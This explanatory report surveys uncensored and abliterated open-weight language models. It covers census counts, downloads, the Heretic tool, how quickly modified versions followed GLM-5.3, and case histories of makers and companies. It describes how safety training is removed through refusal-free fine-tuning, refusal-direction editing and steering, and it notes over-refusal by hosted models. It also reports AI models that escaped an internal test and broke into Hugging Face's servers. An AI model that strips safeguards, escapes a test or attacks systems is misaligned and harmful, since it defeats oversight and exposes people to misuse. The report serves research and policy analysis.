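10a Labs searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and added everything published by 15 prolific accounts. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidate repositories into categories and rejected 5,367 as false positives. The remaining 12,360 repositories comprise 12,182 models and 178 datasets.

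| Census | Period covered | What decided whether an entry counted | Total | Compressed or repackaged copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to July 2025 | A neural network, using descriptions and related models | 11,598 | 8,647 |
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | A keyword match, then a filter for model type | 8,608 | Not separated |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | GPT-5's reading of each entry | 12,360 | 8,164 |

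### Why the totals differ

10a Labs left out everything published before 2024 and searched for more terms, so the increase from 8,608 to 12,360 does not measure six months of growth. The censuses also use different definitions of an uncensored model.

Lin and colleagues count any model as uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, whether or not someone removed them. Their most downloaded example, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.1, was only pretrained, so it had no safety training to remove. Sokhansanj's keyword "roleplay" can also match models that were trained to play fictional characters with no attempt to change their refusals.

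10a Labs rejected 30% of its search results, and Lin and colleagues left 32% of theirs out of their network. Sokhansanj applied no comparable check, so a substantial share of the 8,608 models may not be uncensored. The search terms differed too much to apply either percentage directly to that count.

The checks are also uncertain. No human verified GPT-5's labels for 10a Labs, and an error rate of 5% would mean nearly 900 wrong labels among the 17,727 candidates. Lin and colleagues' network was about 99% accurate on models with known labels, but these were relatively easy to classify because most of the uncensored ones were advertised as such and the censored ones came from established organisations that described their safety work. The network still mistook Meta's Llama-3.2-1B for an uncensored model, apparently because the model's page includes a warning about unpredictable outputs.

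Lin and colleagues also tested 84 of the models labelled uncensored and 22 labelled censored on 55 harmful prompts. The models labelled uncensored answered 69% of the prompts without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23% for those labelled censored. The labels are therefore informative, though a typical "uncensored" model still seems to refuse some requests.

Without the compressed and repackaged copies, Lin and colleagues' total falls to 2,951 models, and 10a Labs' total falls to 4,018, including merges. Even these figures don't match the number of separate releases by developers, because many people edit the same model. Abliterlitics, a project that compares abliterated models, picked 23 versions of Google's small Gemma 4 E4B for one comparison and noted that there may be more.

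### Searches for abliterated models

More recent counts of abliterated models are simpler and come mostly from journalists. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of these models, up from about 600 in 2024. It also cited research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, which found that abliterated models outnumbered those uncensored by other methods.

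*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July. *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (Guézennec, 2026) reports 8,159 by September for the word "abliterated" alone. The second count is higher even though it covers fewer labels. Two months of uploads could explain some of the gap, but a word search also finds models that have the word in their names and not in their tags.

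An online catalogue of abliterated models lists more than 15,000 from over 3,600 authors. It includes repackaged copies and some custom fine-tunes, so it uses "abliterated" more loosely than researchers do. Lin and colleagues identified only 548 abliterated models in mid-2025, because they put compressed copies of such models in a separate category.

### Downloads are not users

The definition of an uncensored model affects download totals even more than it affects the number of models. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads. Lin and colleagues, using data collected two months earlier, reported an average of 15,461 per model, which implies a total of about 179 million. Seven of the ten most downloaded models in their count are developers' own releases, three from Mistral AI and four from the older GPT-Neo and GPT-J series. Those seven account for about 73 million downloads, or 40% of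 Lin and colleagues' total, and most people who downloaded them were probably not looking for an uncensored model.

Even Sokhansanj's figure of 43.1 million downloads is modest for Hugging Face, where a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million at the time. The 8,608 repositories made up about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on the site.

Neither total shows how many people use uncensored models. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads by user, and the totals can overstate the number of users because they include one person's repeat downloads. They can also understate it, because a company needs to download a model only once to serve all its users. Lin and colleagues found that the role-play service Muah.AI, which had over 14,000 active users, ran on two uncensored models. The totals also leave out downloads from other sites, and Sokhansanj had no figures for 837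 of the repositories.

The breakdown of downloads by file type is less certain. Sokhansanj reports that quantized models received only 10.1% of downloads, but the account mradermacher, which specialises in quantizing other people's models, alone received 21.5%. The metadata probably failed to identify many quantized files. A low share is still plausible, since *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that quantized versions of other models received about 4% of downloads across Hugging Face as a whole.

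### Which models people modify

Llama and Qwen are the most common starting points. 10a Labs traced 57% of its entries to models from Western developers and 38% to Chinese ones. Llama makes up 52% of the Western group and Qwen 80% of the Chinese group, so each accounts for roughly 30% of the total. Google's Gemma accounts for about 10% and Mistral AI's models for about 9%.

In Sokhansanj's data, Qwen's share rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards, while Gemma's rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. 10a Labs found that Chinese models rose from 1% of new entries in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and have since stayed between 43% and 51%.

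Sokhansanj suggests that Qwen's multilingual ability and good documentation attracted people who modify models. 10a Labs offers a simpler explanation, that people choose Qwen because it is popular and available. The habits of the most prolific makers fit this explanation. The account huihui-ai used Chinese models for 61% of its originals, but MuXodious used Western ones for 83% and DavidAU for 69%. A proper test would compare Qwen's share of uncensored models with its share of all fine-tuned models, which neither census does.

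Sokhansanj suggests that Microsoft's Phi declined from 3.5% to 1.4% because its safety training may be harder to remove. Hobbyists may equally have lost interest in Phi, and upload counts can't distinguish between these explanations either.

Most of the models are small enough to run on a home computer. Sokhansanj found about 1,750 repositories for models with close to 8.1 billion parameters, by far the most common size, and smaller clusters around 3 billion and 13 billion. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of entries have between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on some mid-range gaming graphics cards even before quantization.

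Lin and colleagues searched the makers' descriptions of the models for tags and found general uncensored content in 44%, sexual role-play in 30% and offensive cybersecurity in 3.6%. A model can fall into more than one group. Tags show what makers advertise, not what users do with the models, but they suggest that sexual role-play is a much larger part of this activity than hacking.

### Many one-time makers and a few prolific ones

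10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that had made an original uncensored model. Of these, 61% had made only one, and together they contributed a little under a fifth of all originals. Another 22 accounts made 31% of the originals, or about 49 each. The remaining accounts, some 390 of them, made about half the originals and averaged four or five each.

Downloads are more concentrated. The top five accounts in Sokhansanj's data received 60.6% of them, and the top 20 received 85.8%. (The article's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, which must be a slip, since 5% of 1,303 accounts is 65 and the top 20 alone received 85.8%.) Some of the top accounts belong to people who only convert and upload models that others have uncensored, so the top accounts are not necessarily the most prolific makers.

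Production is therefore much less concentrated than distribution. The 22 busiest makers produced less than a third of the originals, while a handful of accounts supply most of the downloads.

### From research code to Heretic

Before abliteration, hobbyists mainly uncensored models by fine-tuning them on conversations without refusals. Lin and colleagues found eight scripts that prepare such data by deleting any conversation that contains a stock phrase like "As an AI language model, I cannot". Together, the scripts searched for 227 phrases. Fine-tuning this way still required a suitable dataset and some experience training models.

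Arditi and colleagues' work on the refusal direction offered a way to uncensor a model without retraining it. *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (Labonne, 2024), published on Hugging Face's blog on 13 June 2024, explained the method to hobbyists and supplied code that runs in an online notebook. Other people wrote their own versions. A year later, Lin and colleagues found 548 abliterated models. Of these, 180 named the script used to make them, and between them they used only six scripts.

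These scripts still required some knowledge of how a language model works inside. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's Heretic, which people began using in November 2025, removed that requirement. It tries many edits automatically and looks for one that leaves few refusals while changing the answers to harmless prompts as little as possible. According to the tool's project page, Weidmann's *Heretic* (2025), this takes about 45 minutes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a high-end gaming card. When the search ends, the tool gives the user the option to upload the result to Hugging Face.

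Weidmann also compared Heretic's version of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with two that people had made by hand. Each refused 3 of 100 harmful prompts, and Heretic's version made the smallest change to the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. This was the developer's own test on one model, but it helps explain why experienced makers as well as beginners might switch to the tool.

10a Labs found no models made with Heretic from October 2025 and 132 from November, which was 55.5% of that month's originals. The tool's share was still 54% in the first months of 2026. Makers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Over those four and a half months, the number of accounts that had ever made one grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

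Use of the tool has continued to grow since that census ended. Weidmann first reported on his page that the community had made well over 1,000 Heretic models, and later raised the figure to well over 3,000.

### How much of the rise Heretic explains

Heretic models account for most of the increase, but the number of other models rose too. Monthly originals averaged 89 before Heretic and 338 after it. If Heretic made about 54% of the 338, that is roughly 183 a month, or about three-quarters of the extra 249. The other 155 a month, up from 89, came from people who used another tool or didn't name one.

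This is evidence that Heretic did more than replace older methods, because replacement alone should have reduced the number of other models. It also suggests that something else was encouraging people to make uncensored models at the same time.

The average of 89 a month could be misleading, however, because it covers almost two years in which output may have risen a great deal. A steady climb from 20 originals a month to 158 would average 89. If that happened, output only about doubled after Heretic's release, and the 155 originals made in other ways were in line with the previous level.

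The number of uncensored models was already growing before Heretic. Lin and colleagues counted 42 new ones, including copies, in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. 10a Labs also found that developers were building more applications on uncensored models by mid-2025. But Sokhansanj saw growth slowing by the summer of 2025, so the rise that winter did not simply continue a smooth trend.

New model releases are another possible cause. Sokhansanj noticed that earlier jumps followed major releases such as Llama 2, and attributed the 2025 slowdown to a shortage of notable new models. A run of popular releases in the winter of 2025–26 would have given hobbyists more models to modify, whichever tool they used. But new releases can't easily explain the output of MuXodious, who used Heretic on 72 model families in 79 days. All 72 are unlikely to have been new, so the tool probably also led people to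 go back to older models.

Easier labelling may also have inflated the numbers. Weidmann's example models have "heretic" in their names, so they are easy to find by search. A census might have missed a model that someone uncensored in 2024 and gave an invented name. In 10a Labs' data, 21% of originals don't indicate the method used, and another 17% mention abliteration but no particular tool. Some of these may have been made with Heretic, which would put the tool's share above 54%.

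Heretic's effect on the number of makers is less clear than its effect on output. 10a Labs credits the tool with increasing the number of makers from about 640 to 1,055. That count is cumulative and can only rise, so a more informative measure is the number of new makers per month, which rose from about 29 to about 92. But Heretic users made 4.6 models each on average, and they made roughly 820 originals with the tool in this period, which implies only about 180 users. Even if all of them were new makers, they would be fewer than half of the 415 or so new makers. The rest used other methods or did not mention Heretic.

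Heretic seems to have kept people involved. Only 48.7% of its users stopped at one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning. The real difference may be larger, because Heretic users had less than five months to make a second model. But some of the difference could reflect who chose the tool, since enthusiasts tend to adopt new software first.

A better test would take models released well before November 2025 and compare how many new uncensored versions each one gained before and after that month. New model releases could not directly explain a jump in that count. Searching by each model's original name and checking every derivative for uncensoring would also reduce the effect of clearer labels. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The available evidence supports the view that Heretic caused a large part of the rise in output, but not that it caused all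 of a near-fourfold increase.

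## Release records: how soon modified versions appear

An uncensored version of an open-weight model can be available within days of the original. In the best-documented recent case, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a company was selling access to an uncensored version about three days after the weights became public. The dates for older models are incomplete, so it is hard to say how much faster people have become at producing these versions.

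### Three intervals

Each interval starts on day 0, when anyone can first download the weights. The first ends when someone releases a version and claims that its refusals are gone. The second ends when a copy, edited or unedited, can run on ordinary hardware, meaning a laptop or a home computer with one gaming graphics card. Unedited copies count because people edit and compress models in either order. The third ends when someone other than the maker publishes a test showing that the removal worked.

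Suppose Larkspur-8B, the invented model, comes out on 1 March. A hobbyist uploads an uncensored version on 3 March, and a stranger tests it on 25 March. The first interval is 2 days, the second is zero because an 8-billion-parameter model already fits on some home computers, and the third is 24 days. For the 22 days between the upload and the test, people who download the uncensored version have only the uploader's word that it works.

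The table gives the dates for six releases. "By" marks the latest possible date, and a blank means only that the date is missing. "Own version" means the testers removed the refusals themselves. Such a test proves that removal was possible by then, but it doesn't meet the strict definition of the third interval.

| Model | Weights public | First version claiming removal | First copy for ordinary hardware | First test showing that removal worked |
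| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | | Day 0 (7B) | October 2023 (own version) |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | By 13 June 2024 (day 56) | Day 0 (8B) | Mid-2024 (own version) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | By 9 September 2025 (day 232), distilled model | Day 0 (distilled models) | By October 2025, distilled model |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | | Day 0 (20B) | Before release (OpenAI's own version) |
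| Gemma 4 | 2026 | | Day 0 (E4B) | 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 | 31 August 2026 (day 3), paid service | | By 3 September 2026 (day 6), Flash model |

Some of the latest possible dates may be much later than the actual releases. The Llama 3 date is the date of Labonne's guide to abliteration, which used Llama 3 as its example. The DeepSeek date is the day Sokhansanj finished collecting uncensored models, and the first one based on a distilled R1 was probably released months earlier.

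Most entries in the hardware column are zero because developers usually release small models alongside large ones. DeepSeek's full R1 was far too big for a home computer, but on the same day the company published smaller models trained on R1's output.

### GLM-5.3 day by day

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August 2026 but did not release the weights. Baptista and Chen reported that the company planned to release them in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards.

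Sources disagree about when the weights came out. KIberblick, a German site about AI, reported on 29 August that they had been on Hugging Face since 28 August. noze puts the release on 25 August, three days ahead of schedule, based on a check of Hugging Face on 2 September. Most likely, Z.ai created the page on 25 August, kept it private and opened it on 28 August. The later date also fits Z.ai's account, cited by Vonk, that it held the weights for two weeks.

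The first modified version was commercial. On 3 September, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, said that a start-up called Abliteration had launched a model based on GLM-5.3 on Monday, 31 August. The launch came three days after the weights became public, or six if noze's date is right. The company said it had removed the refusals by orthogonalization, an edit that takes a refusal direction out of the weights.

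| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 August | −14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back the weights |
| 28 August | 0 | The weights become public |
| 31 August | 3 | A company starts selling access to a version without refusals |
| 2 September | 5 | Hugging Face has compressed copies in at least five formats |
| 3 September | 6 | An outsider publishes test results for an edited GLM-5.3-Flash |
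| 17 September | 20 | CAISI publishes its assessment of the original model |
| 29 September | 32 | Anthropic publishes its tests, including one of its own edited version |

The commercial version was on sale 17 days before the US government's CAISI published its assessment of the original. CAISI was not unusually slow, as it had finished assessing the previous model on 8 July, 22 days after the release date it gives (16 June).

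### Early versions that only partly work

GLM-5.3 comes as two models, a main one with 753.3 billion parameters and GLM-5.3-Flash with 321.3 billion. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion for GLM-5.3, which matches the Flash model. The earliest tests of modified versions gave very different results for the two models.

In *Autoresearch*, Suiche (2026) used steering, which suppresses a refusal direction while a model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. Suiche gave the models two sets of 32 requests, one on general harm and one on hacking. With steering, the main model complied with all 32 hacking requests, up from 18. On the general requests, steering raised compliance only from 1 to 12, and stronger steering lowered it to 9. When Suiche allowed longer answers and checked them by hand, only 6 counted as compliant, because the model often began helpfully and then went back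 to refusing.

After Anthropic's much more thorough edit of the weights, which Fasano and colleagues described 26 days later, the model refused at most 12% of clearly harmful requests. The two results come from different methods and prompts, so they don't show how much of the gap was due to time. But they suggest that the first modified version of a very large model may be a poor guide to what a better-funded team can produce a month later.

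Suiche also tested another uploader's edited version of GLM-5.3-Flash. It complied with 28 of 32 general requests when answers were limited to 400 tokens, but with only 19 when they could run to 2,000. The unedited Flash model complied with 1. This is the earliest dated test of someone else's GLM-5.3 edit in these records, and even the lower score shows that the edit removed many refusals. But the test used only 32 prompts, and Suiche publishes rival steering files.

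### Files that fit, and what they lose

Compressed copies of GLM-5.3 appeared almost as quickly as modified ones. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-GGUF*, a quantized copy of the original with its refusals intact, had 74,544 downloads by 2 September, according to noze.

None of this put the main model on a home computer. KIberblick gives the minimum as 217 gigabytes. Spread over 753.3 billion weights, that is

217 × 8 / 753.3 ≈ 2.3 bits per weight

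To fit on a 24-gigabyte gaming card, the model would have to be compressed to about a quarter of a bit per weight, which ordinary quantization can't achieve. Some runtimes can keep part of a model in main memory or on disk, but a model this large would then run very slowly on a home computer.

Even the Flash model is too large. It takes up about 82 gigabytes at 2.05 bits per weight and about 122 at 3.05 bits. Suiche found that the smaller version scored 0.132 on a 40-question exam about operating-system internals and software exploits, half the larger version's 0.264. Both did equally well on simple checks of refusal and general ability. A compressed copy may therefore run on cheaper hardware well before a good one does, and the usual quick tests may not reveal the difference.

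### Whether people have become faster

The 56 days recorded for Llama 3 is only an upper limit, so comparing it with GLM-5.3's three days may overstate how much faster modified versions now appear. Someone may have uploaded an uncensored Llama 3 in its first week. Computing time would not have prevented this, since Volkov's method took only minutes on the smaller Llama 3 model.

The clearer change is in model size. The largest Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters. GLM-5.3 has almost 11 times as many, yet a version advertised as free of refusals still appeared within a week. Several factors could have affected the timing, some in opposite directions.

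Heretic, a ready-made tool that automates the removal of safety training, seems to have greatly increased the number of modified versions. But the time from a model's release to its first modified version depends only on the fastest person, who is often an expert and could have managed without the tool. Automation may still shorten that time slightly, because when more people try, someone is more likely to start on the day of release.

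**Model size.** Anthropic's edit took 2,200 GPU-hours, which is more than 11 days on eight GPUs. Vonk reports Anthropic's estimate that an experienced team would need closer to 600 GPU-hours, or 75 hours on eight GPUs. Renting more GPUs would shorten both times, so a model's size limits who can modify it first more than how soon they can do it. Larger size doesn't seem to make refusals harder to remove, either. Young cites a study of 24 open models in which susceptibility to abliteration depended on the individual model, not its size.

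**New architectures.** Most removal methods are designed for models with one residual stream. GLM-5.3-Flash has four in parallel, so Suiche had to write software that handled each stream separately. An unfamiliar design can delay people who rely on standard tools, but this one delayed a specialist by less than a week. Z.ai also made the model easy to run from the start. According to noze, its model card lists seven ways to run it.

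By 2 September, GLM-5.3-Flash had 441,348 downloads and the main model had 94,403. The first edited version with a published outside test was also a Flash model. But Flash is smaller and has a more permissive licence, so it is unclear whether its popularity or its convenience explains this.

Separating these causes would take dates for hundreds of releases, including obscure ones. The online catalogue of abliterated models, which is updated hourly, records when each model and weight file appeared and how soon modified versions followed each new original model. These records are a far better basis for identifying a trend than six famous releases. However, the timestamps don't show whether an edit worked, so they measure the first interval but reveal little about the third.

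### What the dates miss

Creation dates can mislead in both directions. A developer may create a page days before opening it to the public, as Z.ai probably did, and an uploader can do the same with a modified version. An uploader can also replace the files on an old page, so a new model appears under an old date. If the first uncensored version has been deleted, a search will find the second one, and the interval will look longer than it was.

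Labels are also unreliable evidence that a version's refusals have been removed. Abliterlitics compared 23 versions of Gemma 4 E4B and found that one gave harmful answers exactly as often as the original, 30.8% of the time, so it would be wrong to date the removal of Gemma's refusals from that upload. Download counts don't reliably indicate quality either. In the same comparison, the most downloaded version, with 796,331 downloads, was also the most badly damaged. It gave harmful answers 72% of the time, but its output differed greatly from the original's even on ordinary text.

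Careful testing is slow, which lengthens the third interval. *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a comparison of 12 modified versions with their original, took about 165 hours of GPU time over three and a half weeks. A judge model reviewed 5,200 responses. The most compliant version answered 89.8% of the harmful requests, up from 21.0% for the original. That version worked just as well before anyone tested it, so a long third interval often reflects time spent on testing rather than a delay for users.

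Many modified versions never appear on a model hub. The company selling the edited GLM-5.3 runs it on its own machines and doesn't offer the weights for download, according to Famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). The launch date is known only because the company wanted customers. A criminal group or an intelligence agency would have no reason to announce a modified model. Suiche's steering files for the two GLM-5.3 models are under 3 megabytes each and contain no model weights, so a search for modified models could easily miss them too.

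The first recorded modified version is therefore probably not the first one made. OpenAI, for example, had a version of gpt-oss without refusals before it released the model to the public.

### Time to correct a mistake

Suppose Z.ai had discovered a serious weakness in GLM-5.3's refusals on 28 August and spent two weeks fixing it, the same length of time it had held back the weights. The corrected model would have come out on 11 September, when the commercial version would have been on sale for 11 days. People had downloaded the two originals more than 535,000 times by 2 September. The fix would not have changed those copies, and any one of those people could still have uploaded an edited version.

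A corrected release would still help people who want a safe model and install updates, but it may lose its refusals faster than the first one did, because people may be able to reuse their earlier work. On 31 August, DeepSeek released an experimental vision model made by further training an earlier model. Suiche applied a refusal direction from the earlier model to the new one, which then complied with 31 of 32 harmful requests, up from 1. With a direction computed for the new model, it complied with 27. Both directions worked even though they were very different, with a cosine similarity of −0.32. DeepSeek's extra training was for vision, not safety, so a model retrained to resist the old edit might do better.

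The deadline is therefore day 0 for a flaw that would be dangerous in anyone's hands. The first interval measures only how long people without the skill to edit a model must wait for someone else to do it.

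## Case histories of the uncensored-model community

Hobbyists were publishing uncensored models a year before anyone used abliteration. They deleted the refusals from a training dataset and trained a model on the rest. Companies now sell access to models without refusals, and at least one commissioned its model from a well-known hobbyist. The makers have publicly explained their reasons, some of which are much stronger than others.

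### WizardLM-Uncensored

Around May 2023, Eric Hartford released uncensored versions of WizardLM, a chat model built on Meta's first LLaMA. His *Uncensored Models* explains that the open chat models of the time had learned their refusals from ChatGPT. Their makers had trained pretrained-only models on questions with ChatGPT's answers, some of which were refusals.

Some of the refusals were silly. One entry in WizardLM's data contains a prompt to imagine being a spy and hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotes about success, followed by a refusal to take part in espionage.

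Hartford adapted a script that someone else had written for another model's data. The adapted script deleted refusals, and answers Hartford considered biased, from a set of about 70,000 examples. Hartford then trained LLaMA on the rest, following WizardLM's original procedure as closely as possible. Training the 7-billion-parameter version took about 26 hours on four GPUs.

The first LLaMA had no safety training, so Hartford only had to avoid adding any. In the fine-tuning experiments on Llama 2, by contrast, researchers had to overcome safety training that Meta had already done. Hartford's method does not work on a model whose developer publishes only the safety-trained version.

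A model trained without refusals still learns opinions from its training data. 404 Media asked two of Hartford's models why some races have lower IQs than others, a question ChatGPT refused to answer. Both answered. WizardLM-7B-Uncensored called the topic controversial but said there was "some evidence" for an explanation, while Dolphin-llama2-7b, from Hartford's next family of models, rejected the claim as unscientific.

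The number of people who used WizardLM-Uncensored is hard to estimate. The Hugging Face page for one version, cognitivecomputations' *WizardLM-7B-V1.0-Uncensored*, lists only 24 downloads in a month. A copy of the page for the 13-billion-parameter version in the library of Ollama, a popular runtime, shows 126,500, apparently its total downloads there (*WizardLM Uncensored*). The two numbers cover different versions and periods, but the Hugging Face figure alone would badly understate the project's use.

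### Dolphin, Hermes and role-play models

Dolphin applied the same idea to newer models, including Llama 2 and several from Mistral AI. It became the most widely used uncensored family in the software that 10a Labs examined, powering 30% of the applications. By early 2026 Hartford had published 1,566 repositories on Hugging Face, counting compressed copies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was an early supporter of this kind of work, and 404 Media criticised it for funding AI that would tell people how to kill themselves.

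Nous Research's Hermes models come from a similar tradition but have a broader aim, which is to be easy for the user to direct. Fewer refusals are one result. Training data of this kind can unintentionally remove most of a model's refusals, as Aliev and colleagues found with the related OpenHermes dataset. Nous Research also offers its AI agent software with an optional add-on that removes refusals from other developers' models.

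Role-play models are fine-tuned for fiction and in-character conversation, often sexual. One maker on Hugging Face, SicariusSicariiStuff, has been fine-tuning models on data that contains no refusals since January 2024. The model Tifa-DeepsexV2-7b was built for explicit content and powers the most popular sexual chatbot that 10a Labs found on GitHub.

Sexual role-play looks far more common in counts of models than in counts of applications. Lin and colleagues found that 30% of uncensored models were tagged for it, but only 92 of the 1,643 applications in 10a Labs' data, or 5.6%, were for explicit role-play or storytelling. Most of these 92 were small personal projects. Many role-players probably use general-purpose chat programs, and some use commercial services such as Muah.AI, which don't publish their code.

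### huihui-ai

The account huihui-ai works on a much larger scale, mostly by abliterating other developers' new models. 10a Labs counted 192 original releases from it by March 2026. Other people had turned these into roughly 1,800 compressed copies, or more than nine per release. The average across all makers was 2.4.

Its models appear in fewer applications than Dolphin's (109 versus 499), but those applications are better known. They have 4,264 GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks or likes) in total, or about 39 each, compared with an average of about 7 across all the applications. Many are Chinese-language chat programs.

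Hartford argued in an essay that uncensored models should exist, but huihui-ai's motives have to be guessed from its output. The account edits whatever is new and popular, so it may simply be meeting demand. It has also moved into a more specific market. Stokel-Walker found a huihui-ai collection labelled "CyberStrike-OffSec". "OffSec" is short for offensive security, which means attacking systems, usually to test them.

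### Venice.ai and Abliteration

Venice.ai sells access to 144 AI models for text, images, video and audio. Most of the well-known ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are available elsewhere with their usual safeguards. The company also commissioned Hartford to make an uncensored model, Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition, using fine-tuning and a direct edit of the weights. Venice's own figure for the model's refusal rate is 2.2%.

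Venice charges low prices for its uncensored models. According to 10a Labs, Venice Uncensored 1.1 costs $0.20 per million input tokens and a role-play version costs $0.50. Venice also sells a version of GLM 4.7 Flash made with Heretic.

The weights of the commissioned model are public, and hobbyists have made 73 repackaged copies. Another 77 projects on GitHub use the model or Venice's service, and at least one is a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot once sold to criminals. Venice could close the account of a customer who misused its service, but it cannot cut off someone running one of the copies.

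The start-up Abliteration, founded in Palo Alto in 2025, keeps its edited models on its own machines. It began selling its version of GLM-5.3 within days of the original's release, for work in "offensive cyber, red teaming, and agent testing". (A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.) A spokesperson said the company's models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.

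Despite those limits, the company's AI granted requests for code to steal passwords from the Chrome browser and for help cultivating a dangerous pathogen, according to a TechCrunch test cited in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright, 2026). The limits probably don't come from the edited model itself, and a filter around it is more likely. In experiments on other models, one direction controlled many kinds of refusal at once, so removing almost all of them and leaving exactly two would be difficult.

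The API provider Abliteration lets its customers set rules for how requests are handled. Its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, carries the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." and advertises a tool that checks each request against the customer's own policy. The tool can allow a request, refuse it, rewrite it, remove sensitive details or pass it to a person. In the page's examples, the tool refuses to help someone harass a co-worker and allows a security team to ask for an exploit for a known flaw.

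Letting customers write the policy could work well for a hospital or a security firm that wants to control what its staff do, but it offers no protection against a customer who wants to commit a crime. Abliteration also keeps no record of requests and answers by default. Security firms have good reasons to want that, but it makes misuse harder to trace. The company can still cut off a customer, which is more control than anyone has over a model uploaded to Hugging Face.

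On 23 October 2026, Abliteration launched a cheaper model based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and recommended it to "product owners and defenders". That week, researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language used by roughly seven in ten websites, and companies were rushing to repair their systems. Both defenders and attackers could use a capable model that would discuss exploits.

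### Refusals that get in the way

The makers' most practical complaint is that safety training blocks harmless work. Hartford's example is a novelist whose characters commit rape, torture and murder, as in *Game of Thrones*. Hartford also argues that erotic role-play is legal and that being curious about how a bomb works is very different from building one. Labonne, whose guide introduced many hobbyists to abliteration, accepts that refusals are crucial for preventing misuse but objects that they make a model less flexible.

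Many of Anthropic's own customers made the same complaint after it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, saying the model refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. Gizmodo suggests that Abliteration is aiming at these users.

The best evidence that refusals can do harm comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into the company's servers. It used a malicious dataset to run its own code, stole credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the security team's attempt to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

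The team first tried leading hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company said the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours work that would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log on the team's own hardware, which would have been a reason to use a local model anyway.

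Fortune (2026) reported that the models' failure to help Hugging Face drew even more attention than the break-in. The company was under attack and had a legitimate, urgent task, but the safest models on the market were useless to it. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and benefits when they are popular, but it had little reason to invent an embarrassing delay in its own emergency response.

However, the team used GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had released it. The incident is a strong argument for having a capable open-weight model ready before an attack. It supports removing refusals only indirectly, because the team would have needed an edited version or a weaker model if GLM-5.2 had also refused to read the log. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it shared its experience with the providers.

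Hosting companies could solve part of this problem by giving known defenders access with fewer restrictions. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that the selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But a small company that discovers a break-in on a Sunday may not already be approved for such access, and it can use a local model without asking anyone's permission.

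*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the attackers in a break-in turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test. Within days, Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence, and many of them signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Safety advocates, however, worried about what would happen once open-weight models, whose safeguards people can remove, became as capable as the models that had broken in.

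### Owning a model and publishing it

Hartford's second argument is about ownership. The essay says, "It's my computer, it should do what I want", and compares a model to a toaster, a car, a lighter and a knife. The WizardLM model page uses the same comparison to put all responsibility for the output on the user.

Weidmann, Heretic's developer, similarly told NPR that a model is an information system much like a search engine, and that criminals will use it because it is a tool. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that Heretic simply "turns a model into an answering machine".

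The ownership argument is convincing for someone who edits a model at home to write a violent novel, but weaker as a defence of uploading that model for everyone. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, grants that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but objects to mass distribution of the finished product because it also equips people who couldn't. Tools like Heretic are weakening this objection by making removal easy enough for more people to do themselves.

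Comparing a model to a knife or a search engine also overlooks how conversation can affect the user. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism research consortium NCITE, worries less about the information in the answers than about their tone. Some abliterated models respond to a plan for a bombing with cheerful encouragement, and Hunter imagines the effect on a person who has nobody else to talk to. Abliteration's ban on self-harm suggests that even a company selling unrestricted AI sees a danger in how its models respond to users.

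The encouragement may not be new, since developers train chat models to be warm and helpful. If so, the edit removes the refusal that would have stopped the conversation and leaves the warmth. But Hunter's concern rests on demonstrations, and it would take studies of actual users to show how often a model pushes someone further than they would have gone alone.

### Who decides what a model refuses

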